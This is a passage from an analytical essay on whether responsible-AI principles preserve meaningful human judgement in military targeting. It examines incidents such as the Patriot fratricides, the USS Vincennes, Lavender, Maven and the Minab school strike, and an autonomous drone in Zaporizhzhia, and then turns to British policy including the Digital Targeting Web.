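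Real conditions could make people more or less deferential to a machine than they are in experiments. An officer who knows that a mistake will kill a family may study the picture more carefully than a student would, but may also be under pressure from a superior who expects forty strikes by the evening. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing orders require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, and testing individuals will not reveal the problem. They therefore suggest experiments with whole teams.

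Participants in the West Point test always received a recommendation before they could revise an answer. The test therefore also gives no evidence on how users of software such as Athena AI would respond if it failed to warn them.

### What a rule requiring approval would achieve

Holbrook's experiments kept a human in the loop, since participants decided whether to fire each missile. They would have met a rule that only required a person to approve each strike, even though the advice participants followed was random.

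A stronger rule would require evidence that the reviewers catch errors. A ministry could plant false recommendations among real ones in exercises and count how many the reviewers miss. This would take far fewer trials than the thousands needed to show that recognition software rarely makes mistakes. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 independent planted errors, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 67% and 89%, which is precise enough to tell a useful check from a token one. The planted errors would have to be as rare and as hard to spot as real ones, and the reviewers would need their usual workload. The test should also include correct recommendations, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

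The screen could help by showing the raw image first, recording the operator's own identification and only then revealing the machine's. That would take a few more seconds per target, but it would also give the ministry a continuous record of how often operators changed their minds, and in which direction, without running an exercise.

Under JSP 936, officials rating the remaining risk could use such a test instead of assuming that operators will catch most mistakes. If the result were low, the ministry could give reviewers more time and better evidence and test them again, restrict the system to places where its mistakes would do less harm, or refuse to use it. Keeping the reviewers without fixing anything would do little to prevent a wrongful strike, though the ministry would have someone to blame for it.

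## What weapons used in war show about human judgement

In the laboratory, people often dropped correct answers when a machine contradicted them, but nobody died as a result. Wrongful strikes in war sometimes lead to inquiries that establish what the people involved could see, how long they had and whether they could have stopped the weapon. Commentators tend to call every such strike a loss of human control, which runs together three different failures:

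- Nobody could intervene, because the weapon was acting alone and had no means of receiving an order.
- Somebody could intervene but lacked the information or the time to know that they should.
- Somebody could intervene and had the means to find the mistake, but did not question the machine.

Adding a stop button helps only if nobody could otherwise stop the weapon, so it does not help an operator who already has a button but sees no reason to press it.

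### Patriot and the USS Vincennes

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado on its way back to base and killed both airmen. The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the screen showed it heading straight for the crew. They had about a minute to decide. They checked for the coded signal that friendly aircraft send, got no reply and fired.

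The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found several causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the few that Iraq might have had. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture that other units shared. The crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The board also thought that if the crew had held fire a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

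A person approved this shot, so a rule requiring approval would not have prevented it. The crew could have refused to fire, but almost all the information they had indicated that the target was a missile.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the original Directive 3000.09, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby so that somebody would have to act before anything fired. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, a battery was ordered to make its launchers ready. The officers believed that they would still decide whether to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

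In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It described a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software, which makes sense under heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the enemy made nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software had mistaken only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false. A crew who knew this would have had good reason to hesitate, even with such accurate software.

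The board recommended giving operators more control, which it said would take new software, displays and training. That would count as a design change, but the board recommended it 15 years before the Pentagon adopted its AI principles. Two accidents and ordinary military self-interest were enough to prompt the recommendation.

The USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer was largely right, but crew members misreported the aircraft's signal and wrongly said it was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain had less than five minutes to decide. The large screens in front of him did not show the aircraft's altitude. To tell whether it was climbing, someone had to compare successive readings on a smaller display. Admiral William Crowe, then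 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the Navy's investigation and recommended that the large screens be able to show altitude.

None of the three failures quite describes the Vincennes. The captain could have held fire, correct information was on board, and his crew's mistake was to believe each other over the computer. It is hard to see how telling crews to doubt their computers, a lesson one might draw from the Patriot losses, would have helped. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, later wrote that he had tracked the same aircraft and judged it to be no threat, so two captains using their own judgement that morning reached different conclusions.

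### Lavender

Israel's use of Lavender is much more disputed. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used the program to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew from a sample that about one in ten was wrongly marked. One said that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, and that nobody required him to look at the intelligence behind the recommendation.

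The army denies this account. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the army told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its analysts must examine each target independently.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because a database that cross-references sources could also give people a score. They differ most on what the analysts did with the results, and no outsider has the records needed to settle that. If the officers are right, the check was close to worthless. At 20 seconds a name, one person could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours. An error rate of one in ten would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and checking that each person was male would have caught only the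 errors involving women.

On the officers' account, people could formally refuse each strike, but their superiors had asked them for a check that could hardly ever lead to a refusal. An army that knows 10% of the names on its list are wrong and allows 20 seconds for each has decided how many errors to accept, rather than fallen victim to automation bias. No redesign of the software has become public, which is unsurprising because the army denies that the software does what its critics describe.

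### Maven and the school in Minab

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description of its design. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can confirm or reject the label, select the target, and compare available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. In 2024 the version at Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

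In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS maintains that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but these figures measure only output. The public evidence on accuracy is older and less favourable. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has probably improved since then.

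The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International counted 156 people, 120 of them children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies to coordinates that people have given it, so any effect AI had on the strike came before launch.

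American officials have said little on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, confirmed in March that his forces were using AI and insisted that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*. He later testified that the school's destruction "correlated" with an American attack. CENTCOM received the findings of an independent inquiry in April, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

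A UN fact-finding mission published its own conclusions on 17 September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had hit the school and that the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime. According to the Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, the mission said the Americans had acted on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. It considered this reckless, and not only negligent, because they had been aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object. That conclusion depends on what people failed to check, and would stand whether or not they had used AI. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have done more to make its case convincing.

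Everything else comes from press reports, which rely mostly on unnamed officials and broadly agree on the origin of the error. The school's plot had once been part of the base, but by 2016 a fence separated the two and the plot had its own entrance. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting. The site therefore remained listed as a military facility.

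The press accounts disagree about why nobody caught the error afterwards.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relies on former military officials, who blamed the people who compile target lists. They said the base would have been a "deliberate target", chosen long in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. They said people would also have reviewed it again in the last day or two before the strike.

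Bloomberg's sources give the software a larger role. According to their account in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site, and confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout. The Pentagon had cut CENTCOM's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the site. Officials said in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing shows its software was to blame.

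CNN's account is the most damaging to the commanders. Its sources said that the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review, but that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

Each account describes a different failure. If the reviewers saw only a mistaken record presented as certain, they lacked information. If they assumed that Maven would have detected an outdated record, they failed to question the machine and relied on a check that nobody had built. If commanders overrode the warnings, they ignored the machine, as the crew of the Vincennes did, rather than trusting it too much. All three could be true of different people in the same headquarters, but they require very different remedies.

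Shortage of time only partly explains the strike on the school. If ten teams had worked twelve hours a day for four days (the real numbers are secret), they would have had 480 team-hours, or just under half an hour for each of 1,000 targets. That is enough to look at a recent satellite picture and search the web, and the school had its own website. More time would have saved the children only if somebody had used it to check whether the record was still accurate.

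CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and must refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, so an error that an analyst corrects for one strike may remain there for the next.

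If the reports are right, this is one of the clearest design changes among the weapons and targeting systems discussed here. It serves the American principle that staff should understand and be able to trace how AI reaches its results. Yet the Pentagon had adopted that principle six years before the strike, and Maven apparently lacked these checks until after it, so the deaths seem to have caused the change. As with Athena AI's warnings, a tired reviewer may also take the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound.

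### Drones under jamming in Ukraine

Most AI guidance in Ukraine is last-mile guidance, in which software finishes an attack on a target the operator has chosen. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, according to Hindustan Times. In the ministry's tests, a drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover 500 metres in 18 seconds, so little time would pass between the operator's judgement and the impact.

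The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module from $150 and claims that it makes drones two to five times as likely to hit their targets. Such figures measure successful hits, and nobody has published how many wrong vehicles or people these drones have struck. The software is less reliable when it also has to find the targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them.

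On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others and exploded against the wall of an apartment building, fatally injuring a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and reports in several other outlets drew on a New York Times investigation. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, where the software was to pick out a target, most likely propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar, of the think tank CSIS, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

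The evidence is better than for most such claims. Investigators found small commercial Nvidia computers in two of the drones. The computers were unencrypted, so the investigators could read the code listing the drones' targets. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. But the investigators were Ukrainian, and Ukraine has a stake in the findings.

Nobody could intervene after launch, so this is the purest example of that failure. It is less clear that autonomy caused these three deaths. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station. It seems to have missed the station's tanks rather than mistaken an apartment block for one, and a shell or a piloted drone with a jammed link could also have missed. The design removed the chance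 that a pilot would see people sheltering by the wall and turn away, though a pilot ordered to blow up a petrol station in a city might not have done so. People made what was arguably the worst decision, which was to attack the petrol station at all.

A drone that only completes an attack on a target its operator chose may have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that picks its own targets. Investigators could tell which kind this was only because they had the wreckage and could read the code, which a more careful army would have encrypted.

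### What a person adds, and how judgement fails

The cases above all involve people working with machines, but *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistake in which machines played almost no part. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

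The sources all agreed about who was there, but they were wrong. Ramos does not analyse why, but agreement among observers is much weaker evidence if one of them has told the others what to expect. Soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is close tend to take the people they see for the enemy. The reviewers in Minab may have been in a similar position, since they all apparently started from the same classification. Adding reviewers provides little extra protection if they all check the target against the same wrong record.

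Ramos still wants a person to make the lethal decision in ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that soldiers work out which from context and behaviour, while software only compares patterns. His own story doesn't support this well, because an experienced officer with elite troops and plenty of support misread the scene. The story is better evidence about responsibility, because he told his commander at once that the decision had been his, and nobody had to search through designers, testers and operators to find someone who could honestly say so.

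He also thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. He would use machines to challenge a person's judgement, which is almost the reverse of having a person approve a machine's recommendation. The new checks in Maven are an attempt to do the same.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse a sensor. That fits the general case for treating a ship's defences differently from a drone over a town. But an aircraft that is easy to detect can still be misidentified, as the Tornado was in controlled airspace and the Iranian airliner was over the sea.

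### Which failures a design principle could prevent

| Case | What failed | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew lacked information and time | Narrower missile criteria and a link to the wider air picture |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Officers apparently did not realise that readying the launchers would fire them | A separate command to fire |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The crew misread or disbelieved correct data | Altitude, and its direction of change, on the main screen |
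| Lavender, on the officers' account | Reviewers barely questioned the list | A longer review of the underlying intelligence |
| Minab, on Bloomberg's account | Reviewers had a stale record and expected software to catch it | Linked databases and the age of each record on screen |
| Minab, on CNN's account | Commanders overrode warnings | A lock on old records until somebody checks them again |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Nobody could intervene after launch | A link or an automatic abort, and a different choice of target |

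Design principles are most likely to prevent weapons that nobody can stop, because testers can check the off switch that the American and NATO principles call for. Jamming limits the use of a radio link to stop a drone, but engineers can still program the drone to abort its attack if it cannot detect a clear path to its target. The principle does not bind states that have not accepted it, such as Russia, which built the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia.

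A principle of understanding could prevent some of the failures in which people lacked information. If designers had taken it to mean that reviewers must see when somebody last confirmed what a building was, the screen for Minab might have shown a date years in the past. But the analyst's note was in a different system, so a team that applied the principle correctly to Maven alone could still have missed it. The principle would also have to cover the databases, which are old and are not AI. A shortage of time would be even harder to fix this way, because people, not the software, gave the order to prepare 1,000 targets in a few days.

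Design helps least when people could get the information they need but do not ask for it. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. Engineers could go further than a warning and make the software keep any record older than a year off a strike list until an analyst had looked at a new picture. Commanders in a hurry would want an override, and if CNN's sources are right, they would have used it. The lock would then only record who decided to go ahead, as a good log does. That record would be useful, but a poor substitute for a commander willing to strike 900 targets on the first day instead of 1,000.

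### What the record of incidents leaves out

We know about these cases because they went wrong. When an analyst looks at a yellow box, recognises a school and rejects the target, no strike follows and the press does not report it. Human review would look like a valuable safeguard that failed once if reviewers at CENTCOM had rejected 200 bad targets that week, but like a formality if they had rejected none. The Pentagon presumably knows how many they rejected, but it has not published the figure.

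Secrecy also distorts which failures we hear about. The loss of the Tornado led to a public inquiry because allies had killed British airmen. Minab became a scandal because so many children died beside a known base and pieces of the missile survived. A mistaken strike on four men in a lorry may never be investigated, even internally. The number of wrongful strikes on Iran is disputed, since the UN mission also blamed American forces for one on a sports centre in Lamerd, and CENTCOM had denied making any strike in the city that day.

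The most important missing evidence is what people would have done without Maven. The stale record was older than the war plan, and officers working from paper lists would have had the same wrong entry. But CSIS estimates that Maven made it possible to strike ten times as many targets in a day. A headquarters that could strike only 100 a day might have left a minor naval base in Minab until later, when somebody had time to check it properly, or it might still have hit the school on the first morning. Maven could therefore have contributed to the deaths without making an error, by increasing the number of targets that could be struck that day.

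Armed forces could fill part of this gap themselves. They hold old target lists and now know which entries were mistakes. They could give the same list to two groups of officers, one with the software and one without, and count how many schools each group approves as targets.

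## Whether the principles have shaped British programmes

Only a programme's records can show why its engineers designed an operator's screen as they did, though a wrongful strike may reveal what the operator could not see. For Britain, the public record consists mainly of the government's reply to a parliamentary inquiry, a report by officials on how they apply the principles, some procurement papers, and slides that a targeting team showed to industry. These documents contain much more about posts, training and ambitions than about any particular weapon.

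### The Lords inquiry

In December 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, published *Proceed with Caution*, its report on AI in weapons. The government replied in February 2024, 20 months after the Ministry of Defence adopted its principles. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (Ministry of Defence, 2024), ministers shared most of the committee's aims but resisted several of its demands.

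| What the committee asked for | What the government replied |
|---|---|
| Working definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons | Refused "at this time" |
| Yearly figures for spending on AI in defence | Too hard to separate from the cost of larger systems, though the ministry is exploring ways to give a better picture |
| Human control at every stage of a weapon's life | Already committed to it, with controls that vary by weapon and setting |
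| Training that enables operators to override a weapon | Agreed, though operators need less technical knowledge than engineers |
| Enough information for Parliament to scrutinise policy | Agreed, with "suitable information" on classified programmes |

The committee proposed defining a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. Ministers objected that people would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty ban, and that a definition based on what a system could do would include weapons whose controls stop them from acting alone. The second objection is reasonable for a drone whose autonomy depends on a software setting.

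But because the government refuses to define the term, nobody outside the ministry can check its claim that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. A ship's gun in automatic mode arguably meets the committee's definition. Without a definition from the government, designers also can't ensure that a weapon stays within what is permitted.

Ministers said human involvement means that qualified people "exercise judgement to influence, direct or limit" a system's behaviour at many points in its life. They traced this approach to papers that Britain gave the UN talks in 2018 and 2020. They also said the commitment to human control came from international law and that the principles reinforced it. If so, the commitment predates the principles, so a British weapon that keeps a person involved is not by itself evidence that the principles worked.

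The committee also wanted the government to show that humans would have enough control over its weapons to comply with the law. Ministers answered by listing policy, testing and training before use; targeting procedures and monitoring during use; and investigations and software updates afterwards. Somebody could catch a problem at these stages, but an outsider would also need to know what the checks had found.

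### The senior officers' report

After the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its instructions for applying the principles, 17 defence organisations each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The organisations range from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. Each officer must make sure their organisation has processes for addressing the principles, and must submit a yearly statement backed by evidence that auditors can check. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises these statements.

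The officers have less power than their title implies. They do not develop, test or certify AI systems and are not responsible for deploying them. The ministry calls the role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". Project leaders manage most risks themselves and pass the more significant ones upwards. This keeps decisions with people who know the system, but the person who decides whether to report an awkward problem may also be responsible for delivering the project.

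The ministry judged its implementation to be at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and several had updated their internal policies. Some had adapted the ministry's central assurance framework to their own work. A minority said they were not yet using AI. Technical experts sometimes supported the senior officers in addition to their main jobs, but according to the statements, dedicated teams were important, particularly in larger organisations.

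These changes have an unusually clear cause, because the organisations appointed the officers in response to JSP 936, which the ministry wrote to put the principles into practice. But the changes are procedural. In its account of governance and training, the ministry names no project that was redesigned or stopped. It says the policy enabled teams to proceed "with greater confidence" and helps to accelerate AI adoption. Clear rules probably do help teams and suppliers move faster. However, officials are unlikely to describe a weapon they rejected in a report written to show progress.

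One passage may narrow the British standard of context-appropriate human involvement by linking the need for a person to intervene to the legal obligations of that person's role. The 2022 principles called human judgement over outcomes "essential" without limiting it to what the law requires. If Sari is right that the law lets a machine verify targets when it can do so well enough, a standard based only on legal duties would require people to intervene less often. However, the passage is badly worded, and any change may be unintentional.

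The ministry also set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021, with members from defence, universities, industry and civil society. The panel helped to develop the principles and has since reviewed draft policies and real case studies. By October 2025 it had met ten times, or roughly once every five months. At that rate it can improve a policy, but it cannot follow the design of software that engineers may revise every few weeks. It can only advise and challenge, so a project team that disagrees with it can carry on.

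### The Digital Targeting Web

The clearest test of the principles is the Digital Targeting Web, a project that began after the ministry had adopted them. The ministry announced it in May 2025, and a defence review the following month pledged more than £1 billion for it. POST, which provides research for Parliament, describes the web as a series of interconnected systems. According to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, the government committed to delivering a first working version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027.

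The web connects sensors, "deciders" and "effectors", which include weapons and electronic jammers. If a satellite detected what might be a rocket launcher, software in the web could find the nearest available drone, send it to look closer, compare the new picture with other intelligence, and offer a commander a choice of guns within range. Without the web, staff in several headquarters would have to coordinate much of this themselves.

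The commander is not technically necessary to this process. In the RUSI paper *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) describe how a drone could investigate a satellite's detection and instantly send the coordinates to an artillery unit, with no human involvement. They are describing what the technology could allow, not a system the ministry has built. But they expect people to remain necessary for many decisions, because an enemy can broadcast false radio signals and a real headquarters may be in a town full of civilians.

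The first version is mostly about moving data. DSEI, the London arms fair, quotes Rear Admiral Stroude as making secure data-sharing his top priority. The first version would prioritise the computers that host the software on operations and connect to targeting projects that the Royal Air Force and Royal Navy already have. Connecting British databases matters for human judgement because it could prevent a mistake like the one behind the Minab strike, but it could also spread a wrong record to every headquarters within seconds. Engineers could require each record to show its source and the date somebody last checked it, which will be much easier now than after dozens of systems have joined the web.

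Somebody would need the authority to impose that requirement. The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) tells industry that the web will have federated governance, with "lightweight central orchestration" and products owned by the separate parts of the armed forces. This suits a project that connects so many existing systems, but it may be unclear who is responsible for a failure that crosses several of them. The British principle of responsibility forbids deployment without clear lines of responsibility. RUSI recommends publishing common technical standards and giving the web's leaders more authority, mainly so that they can deliver it, but that authority would also help them enforce a safeguard.

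The ministry is also buying targeting software for land forces under a programme called Asgard. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that 26 companies won places on a four-year contract in January 2026. The contract covers five types of work: data integration, "accelerators", applications, storage and computing, and services. None is specifically for testing or assurance, though "services" could include both. The British commitment to context-appropriate human involvement covers weapons that attack targets, so it doesn't set how long an officer will have to check each recommendation from this software.

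### Human by exception

In March 2026 the Defence Targeting Enterprise, a Ministry of Defence body, presented slides about the web to industry. Tollast and colleagues quote one of its strategic principles as "automation by default, human by exception".

Software can automate tasks such as forwarding a satellite picture or calculating which gun is in range without having the autonomy to choose whom to kill, and having an officer approve every data transfer would waste time. If the slogan applies only to such tasks, people can still judge every strike carefully, but if it also applies to choosing targets, they would examine only the cases the software referred to them.

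Such a system could catch more mistakes than one in which people review everything. As an invented example, suppose the web nominates 1,000 targets in a day, 20 of them are wrong, and reviewers have 100 hours in total.

| Arrangement | Time per target reviewed | Wrong targets that reviewers see | Share they catch | Wrong targets caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review all 1,000 | 6 minutes | 20 | 30% | 6 |
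| Software refers 50, including half of the wrong ones | 2 hours | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Software refers 50, including a tenth of the wrong ones | 2 hours | 2 | 90% | About 2 |

With these figures, review by exception does better only if the software refers more than a third of its mistakes to a human reviewer. It might do that with blurred pictures, because its confidence would be low. It would probably not do that with an out-of-date record that nobody doubts, such as the one for the Minab school, according to Bloomberg.

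Suppliers pay attention to what a customer says it wants, even on a slide that is not a contract requirement. The team may have meant something modest by "human by exception", but a company that hears the phrase will probably design for a few people handling referrals. Adding a proper review of every target later would mean changing the screens, the staffing and the expected speed. According to Tollast and colleagues, even the practitioners who will use the web do not share an understanding of how their role will change.

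### Safeguards that must not slow targeting

Another of the web's strategic principles, on the same slides, was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues think this fundamentally misunderstands safeguards, which cannot speed up targeting because they add steps and therefore take time.

They are right about a check made during an attack, but some safeguards can save time overall. If lawyers and commanders spend a week agreeing how to identify a particular air-defence radar and where forces may attack it, officers will have fewer questions to settle when one appears. Good records of protected sites help in a similar way. The team may have had such preparation in mind.

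The second half of the slogan is harder to defend. Any check that can catch a wrongful attack must sometimes delay or prevent an attack, and a legal review must sometimes delay or block a weapon. If ethics must never constrain the tempo, nobody can reject a fast system on the grounds that it leaves people too little time to judge. Read literally, the slogan rules out the strongest of the four grades of effect on design before anyone has proposed a weapon.

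Tollast and colleagues found that some practitioners also doubted the need for such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards, because Britain's enemies do not feel bound by them. Policy officials were more cautious and spoke of increasing speed and capacity while maintaining quality. The paper gives no count of interviewees, so readers cannot tell how common either view is. Four technology and defence companies supported it financially. One of them, Leonardo, has a place on the Asgard contract, but the paper's criticism of the rush for speed does not obviously help a company that sells targeting systems.

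Speed also affects who is responsible. In a war with hundreds of strikes a day, Tollast and colleagues expect mid-level and even junior commanders to authorise most attacks, while ministers bear the political consequences of "actions outside their control". Under British policy, a duty holder should not accept the role without control in proportion to the risks, which anticipates part of this problem. Ministers could meet this standard by setting precise limits in advance, such as which kinds of target need a more senior decision, and Tollast and colleagues suggest something similar. If ministers delegate without such limits, everyone in the chain may have a clearly assigned responsibility but too little control to justify it.

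### Taking people out of the loop

In May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, said there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain also needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional.

Carns denied that his position conflicted with government policy, according to *Βρετανία* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026), a Greek report on the interview. He said some British missile systems could already find and attack targets with limited human intervention, and that Britain would continue to follow strict rules.

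Whether he is right depends on what he meant by taking the human out. The Financial Times described the existing constraint as requiring people always to choose the targets, but under the 2022 policy they may instead set limits in advance. A minister can therefore buy more weapons that find their own targets within such limits without changing the policy. But the officials who want human involvement to be optional are asking for something the policy rules out.

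Their request is also some evidence that the policy has an effect, because people seldom lobby to relax a rule that doesn't restrict them. They may have misunderstood the rule, and the newspaper's description suggests this is easy to do, but even a misunderstood rule can discourage a team from proposing a design.

The government changed soon afterwards. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, recounts that by 1 September Britain had a new prime minister and its third defence secretary of the summer. The Defence Investment Plan, which sets out what the ministry means to buy, had also come out. In a passage of the plan that Drone Wars UK quotes, the ministry describes a new centre for uncrewed systems in Swindon as "supporting the Digital Targeting Web". This links British drone development to the targeting project, but the passage does not cover who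 must approve a strike. New ministers could answer that question quite differently from Carns without changing the 2022 policy, because they would only have to take a different view of what is appropriate.

### Whether the principles yielded or always allowed this

These events could mean that the principles are weakening under pressure. Four years after the ministry adopted them, a minister was talking about removing people from the loop, and a project team was telling industry to expect people in the loop only by exception.

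On the other reading, the principles always allowed this. The 2022 policy was meant to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI, and the slide about tempo repeats that contrast almost word for word. In its 2024 reply to the Lords, more than two years before Carns's interview, the government said that a battle at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomous functioning than a complex urban environment.

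The second reading fits the texts better. But if human involvement varies with context, it should differ between weapons, whereas a default of automation treats them all alike until somebody makes an exception. Much of the web's work would concern targets on land, where the government thought that surroundings could call for more human involvement. Carns justified removing people partly by saying that adversaries would not hold back. The 2024 reply lists the "nature of possible threats" among the factors that determine human involvement, so his argument is relevant, but it is a weak reason to check a target such as a building less carefully.

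The principles have withstood this pressure because their wording is loose. The ministry can leave that wording unchanged while the people who build and buy weapons gradually accept less human judgement as "appropriate". A minimum review time for each use of the web would guard against this, but only if officials kept to it when commanders asked for more targets.

### The grade, and what secrecy hides

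The public evidence puts the ministry as a whole at the second of the four grades, a procedure added. It now has the senior officers, their yearly statements and the new training, partly because of the principles. Kainos's account of its workshops suggests that the principles also changed some experimental designs, but outsiders cannot verify that account. The Digital Targeting Web is too unfinished to grade confidently. If its slides are a fair guide, the team building it wants ethics to help the project progress and does not expect ethics to rule anything out.

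Other evidence may be secret. For classified programmes, the government promised Parliament suitable information through "appropriate mechanisms", a phrase that allows it to brief a few members privately. Such briefings may provide real scrutiny, but the public can't learn from them whether a weapon changed.

*MoD AI projects list shows UK is developing technology* (2023), by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, drew on a list of projects that the ministry released under freedom of information law. The list includes Project Omniscient, which a small company, Cubica Technology, originally undertook. The group says the projects it picked out could all contribute to autonomous weapons. That may be true, but image-recognition software could also help an operator notice a school, and readers cannot tell from a project's name which controls its engineers added or why.

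Publishing a weapon's early requirements, its risk assessments and the reasons for each important change could help an enemy defeat it. The ministry could more safely publish a yearly count of the projects that officials sent back for redesign or refused on ethical grounds, because the total would not reveal how any weapon performs.

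## Whether the principles have shaped American programmes

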